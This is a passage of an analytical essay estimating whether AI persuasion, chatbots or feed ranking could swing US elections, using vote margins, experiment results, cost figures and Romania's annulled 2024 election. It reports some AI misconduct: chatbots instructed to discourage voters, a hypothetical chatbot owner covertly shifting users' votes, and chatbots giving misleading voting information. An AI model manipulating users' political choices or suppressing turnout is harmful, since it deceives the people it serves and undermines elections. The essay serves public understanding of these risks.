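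In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) did the reverse and took ads away. For six weeks before the 2020 election, they removed political ads from the feeds of some of the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in their study. They detected no effect on turnout, knowledge, polarisation or how people felt about the candidates. Most presidential ads were aimed at the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so many were not meant to change minds.

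### Why "no detectable effect" is not the same as no effect

According to a summary of the same research for the Cato Institute, an extra $1,000 of advertising could have gained a party at most 30 net votes, compared with about six for television in earlier research. The true figure for Facebook and Instagram may well be zero, but 30 votes would be a bargain, and an experiment with more than 60,000 people could not rule it out.

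Presidential elections can turn on shifts of that size:

| Election | Closest deciding states | Combined margin | Voters who would have had to switch | Share of voters in those states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Florida | 537 | 269 | 0.005% |
| 2016 | Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin | about 78,000 | about 39,000 | 0.28% |
| 2020 (for a tie) | Arizona, Georgia, Wisconsin | about 44,000 | about 22,000 | 0.19% |
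| 2024 | Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin | about 230,000 | about 115,000 | 0.71% |

Kalla and Broockman's range goes up to 0.55 points. An effect within that range could have reversed the results of the 2000, 2016 and 2020 elections, but not the 2024 election, if one side's campaigning had reached everyone in the deciding states.

A larger experiment could narrow the range, but the sample needed quickly becomes impractical. To reliably detect a shift of 0.19 points with a simple comparison, researchers would need to know how about a million people in each group had voted. Aggarwal and colleagues had 288,000 people in their control group, and their records showed only whether people had voted, not for whom.

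To decide the 2024 election, AI content would have had to move a net 0.71% of all voters in the three states, more than five times Kalla and Broockman's best guess for the effect of campaign contact. It would have had to do this with almost no paid AI advertising and no known fake that reached most of those voters. This is very unlikely, though nobody can prove it didn't happen. A similar amount of AI content would be harder to dismiss in an election as close as 2020, and in one as close as 2000, almost any influence could have decided the result.

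X's ranking would also have needed a large effect to account for the margin. If a fifth of voters in the three states used X, 3.6% of those users would have had to switch to Trump because of the ranking. In the 2023 feed experiment, ranking moved some opinions to the right but did not change party loyalty.

### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay made the fullest case against alarm in *Don't Panic Yet*, published in July 2025. They start from the same research on campaigning and conclude that mass persuasion is hard with any tool, because messages seldom override voters' existing loyalties, interests and identities.

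Five months later, chatbot experiments complicated this. According to 404 Media, the pro-Harris chatbot's effect on likely Trump voters was four times that of video ads from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. But Simon and Altay had already accepted that language models can persuade people paid to talk with them. They doubted that people would talk with chatbots unpaid, and the eight-week stealth experiment of 2026 has since supported that doubt.

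They also argue that people have limited attention and that most false content goes unseen. The internet already offers more of it than anyone wants, and those who consume a lot of it tend to seek it out. Making more would matter only if there were unmet demand. In one study of viral WhatsApp messages during India's 2024 election, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 contained AI content. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found AI in about 6% of the false election claims it collected.

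This argument is strong for a national audience but weaker for a small one. Members of a county Facebook group would see posts from twenty invented residents without looking for them. Simon and Altay partly accept this point, saying that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available.

They point out that people who want to mislead have had photo editing for decades and often don't use it. A blurry phone video that the BBC shares will convince more people than a perfect one from a stranger, and AI cannot make a stranger trustworthy. That is true of the account that posts a fake, but a cloned voice exploits people's trust in its owner. The New Hampshire robocall used Biden's voice and a local Democrat's phone number for this reason.

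Their doubts about personalised messages have held up best. They cited studies in which messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than general ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues later found that personal details added less than half a point to a chatbot's effect. Their point about campaigns' habits has held up less well. In 2024 most campaign teams used AI for jobs such as drafting emails, and many staff did not know how to do more. But by 2026 campaigns were spending $187 million to show AI ads, and dozens had hired chatbots to answer texts.

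They were also sceptical that AI companions could change people's politics, because even spouses rarely change each other's. But people tend to marry someone who already agrees with them, which leaves little to change. People rarely choose a chatbot for its political views, so marriage may be a poor guide to a chatbot's influence.

The authors expected that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts at deliberate manipulation by an AI company, and that these attempts would cause a backlash. Users did notice Grok's remarks about South Africa within hours. But subtle attempts are the ones that matter here, and the authors say they cannot rule them out.

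Finally, Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, it would have left traces, such as a gap between polls and results. A change of several points probably would have, but a change of 0.71 points would not, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. They acknowledge this limit, concluding that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. Their disagreement with people who issue warnings is therefore smaller than it looks. It is mostly about how likely a subtle effect is to occur where it could change the outcome, and how much worry that deserves compared with older problems such as restrictive voting rules and the intimidation of election officials.

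### How many people would it take?

In the official 2024 returns, Trump won Pennsylvania by 120,266 votes, Michigan by 80,103 and Wisconsin by 29,397. Harris had 226 electoral votes, and the 44 from these states would have given her exactly 270. To win all three, she would have needed about 115,000 Trump voters to switch to her (60,000 in Pennsylvania, 40,000 in Michigan and 15,000 in Wisconsin), fewer than any other winning set of states would have required.

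If a persuasion campaign for Harris had changed the vote of one in every 100 people it reached, and all those changes had lasted until election day, it would have had to reach 11.5 million people to change the result, or 71% of the 16.1 million who voted in the three states. If only a third of the changes had lasted, as in Rand's experiments after about a month, it would have had to reach three times as many people. If the other side had also won back half of those remaining votes, the number would double again.

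| Votes changed at first | Share that lasts | Share the other side wins back | People to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | None | 11.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | A third | None | 34.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | A third | Half | 69 million |
| 4 in 100 | A third | Half | 17 million |
| 10 in 100 | A third | Half | 7 million |
| 10 in 100 | All | None | 1.1 million |

In the three middle rows, the campaign would need to reach more people than voted. If it persuaded one in 800 of the people it reached, which is Kalla and Broockman's best guess and already allows for the effect fading, it would need to reach 92 million.

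A rate of 4 in 100 is generous, since few people in the American chatbot experiment changed how they planned to vote. The rates in the table are also averages over everyone reached, including Harris supporters, who were already voting for her. Trump received 8.1 million votes in the three states, so one in 70 of his voters would have had to switch to Harris.

The calculation also assumes that the campaign knew which states to target. Seven states seemed close before the election. If the campaign had spread its effort evenly over all seven, it would have had to change about 270,000 votes to carry Pennsylvania, because most of those votes would have been in states that it was going to lose anyway or had already won.

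The 2024 campaign shows why simply multiplying ad spending by an estimate of votes per dollar can mislead. *Election Advertising on Meta, Google, and Snapchat in 2024* (Fowler, Floyd and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 22 July and Election Day, the Harris campaign spent $338 million on television and radio and $246 million on Meta and Google, while the Trump campaign spent $260 million and $72 million, respectively. At six votes per $1,000, the $252 million difference should have been worth about 1.5 million votes to Harris, yet she lost all seven close states.

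Harris's advertising may still have helped, since Wisconsin moved towards Trump by about 1.5 points from 2020 and Pennsylvania by about 3, while the country as a whole moved by about 6. The difference could have other causes, such as the larger shift among voters in big cities elsewhere. In any case, the first $1,000 of advertising probably has far more effect than the last, and the same is likely true of AI conversations.

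### What would it cost?

In December 2025, an article in MIT Technology Review estimated that anyone could generate personalised conversations for every registered voter in the country for less than $1 million. The estimate was based on 174 million voters, ten short exchanges with each, and OpenAI's prices for developers. The arithmetic is correct and comes to a little over half a cent per voter.

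But that is only the cost of producing the text. Acronym spent $4.46 per voter, nearly 800 times as much, to show people its ads for eight months, and people clicked on its news ads only about 1% of the times they appeared. At that rate, reaching 174 million voters would cost $776 million.

Text messages are cheaper to send, but few people answer. In Wisconsin's 2026 court election, about 1% of the voters texted by a campaign chatbot replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted everyone who voted in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin in 2024 would have had about 160,000 conversations, and 71% of them would have had to end with a Trump voter switching sides to change the result. To have 11.5 million conversations, it would have had to send 1.15 billion texts, or 71 to each voter. At an assumed 3 cents each, the texts would have cost about $34 million, but many voters would probably have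 blocked the number before receiving all 71.

Voters also pay, in time. Six minutes from every registered voter, the length of the American chatbot conversations, is 17 million hours.

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments that give more realistic figures. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Changing 115,000 votes with a chatbot would then cost between $5.5 million and $8.6 million, or up to $26 million if a third of the changes lasted. That is less than a twentieth of what Harris's campaign spent on advertising. If campaigns could really persuade that many voters at that price, they would already have done it. The researchers found that traditional methods are still easier to scale up, because a campaign can always buy more television slots but can't make another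 million people want to talk to a chatbot.

Companies whose products people already use every day do not have this problem. In October 2026, 8% of adults were getting election information from chatbots. The same share of 2024 voters in the three states would be about 1.3 million people, whom a chatbot's owner could reach at no extra cost. To reverse the result, the owner would have had to change the votes of nearly 9% of them, all in the same direction, without a journalist or an employee finding out. In an election as close as 2020's, the share would be a little over 2%.

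### Results that change without anyone changing their mind

To reverse the 2024 result through turnout alone, about 230,000 Trump voters in the three states would have had to stay home, twice as many as would have had to switch to Harris. If ads like Acronym's had lowered turnout among all of Trump's voters there by 0.3 points, he would have lost about 24,000 votes, a tenth of the number needed. Still, turnout is a plausible target for AI. 404 Media notes that the chatbots in the American experiment were also instructed to make the other candidate's supporters less likely to vote, and chatbots have proved good at getting people to sign petitions.

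False information about how to vote can also keep people at home. Chatbots' mistakes, which hurt both parties, are unlikely to decide a presidential election. If about half a million Americans received a misleading answer in 2026, and a similar number did in a presidential year, about 50,000 of them would be in the three states. Suppose that one in ten of those people lost their vote and that 60% of those who did supported the same candidate. That candidate would lose a net 1,000 votes across the three states, while Trump won Wisconsin alone by 29,397.

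The effects would not cancel out in this way if someone deliberately sent false voting dates to one party's voters. But to matter, the operation would have to reach millions of people, and many of them would also hear news of it. Election officials can correct a false date in one sentence, which is much easier than correcting a false impression of a candidate. The danger is greatest in the last hours of voting and in a state with a margin as close as Florida's in 2000.

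After the vote, the aim of fabricating evidence of fraud is to get officials, courts or members of Congress to reject a count, rather than to persuade the public. Trump and his allies tried this in 2020 without AI. One of their best-known exhibits was genuine security footage from a counting centre in Atlanta, which they falsely claimed showed workers pulling out suitcases of illegal ballots. Investigators found nothing improper, and Trump's side lost nearly all of its lawsuits, of which there were more than 60. But two of the workers received threats and had to leave their homes.

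An AI video would probably not persuade a court, where someone has to testify to where a recording came from. It might be more likely to persuade a local board. In June 2022, the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines, and certified it only after the state supreme court ordered them to. Congress has since made it harder to use such disputes in a presidential election. A 2022 law requires states to certify their electors by a fixed date, and requires a fifth of the members of each chamber to support an objection before Congress will debate it.

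Believable fakes could still make a close result harder to accept. Simon and Altay point out that warnings about AI may do some harm here too. People who have heard for years that AI can steal elections may be quicker to believe that it stole the one their candidate lost.

### The election that Romania annulled

Suspected manipulation has already overturned one presidential election. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round in Romania with about 23% of the vote. He said he had spent nothing on his campaign. He was due to face Elena Lasconi in the runoff, a liberal who had beaten the prime minister to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes.

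On 4 December the president released intelligence documents describing a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and payments of about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. Two days later, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. It had confirmed the first-round result earlier that week. The judges cited undeclared funding and the use of digital technology and AI in ways that were not transparent and broke electoral law.

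Nobody has established how many votes the TikTok campaign won. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the prime minister, who came third. To have put him in the runoff, the campaign needed to win him at most about that many of his 2.1 million votes, or one in six, and fewer if some of those voters would otherwise have backed the prime minister. That is possible for an unfamiliar candidate in a crowded field, where few voters had a firm preference. It would be much harder for a nominee in an American general election, whom voters have known for months or years.

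It was also unclear who was responsible. The intelligence services suggested that the campaign resembled Russian operations, but the Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

The court ruled on whether the contest had been fair, so it did not need to know how many votes had changed. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that classified intelligence alone should not be enough to annul an election and that courts should set out their evidence. The authorities then barred Georgescu from the new election. Another far-right candidate, George Simion, won the first round in May 2025 with about 41%, nearly twice Georgescu's share in the annulled vote, but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest.

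No American court has ever annulled a presidential election, and there would hardly be time to hold another before the president's term begins on 20 January. The nearest precedent involved a seat in the House of Representatives. In February 2019, North Carolina's election board ordered a new election in one district after it heard evidence that a Republican operative had run an illegal scheme with postal ballots. Voters there did not choose their representative until September.
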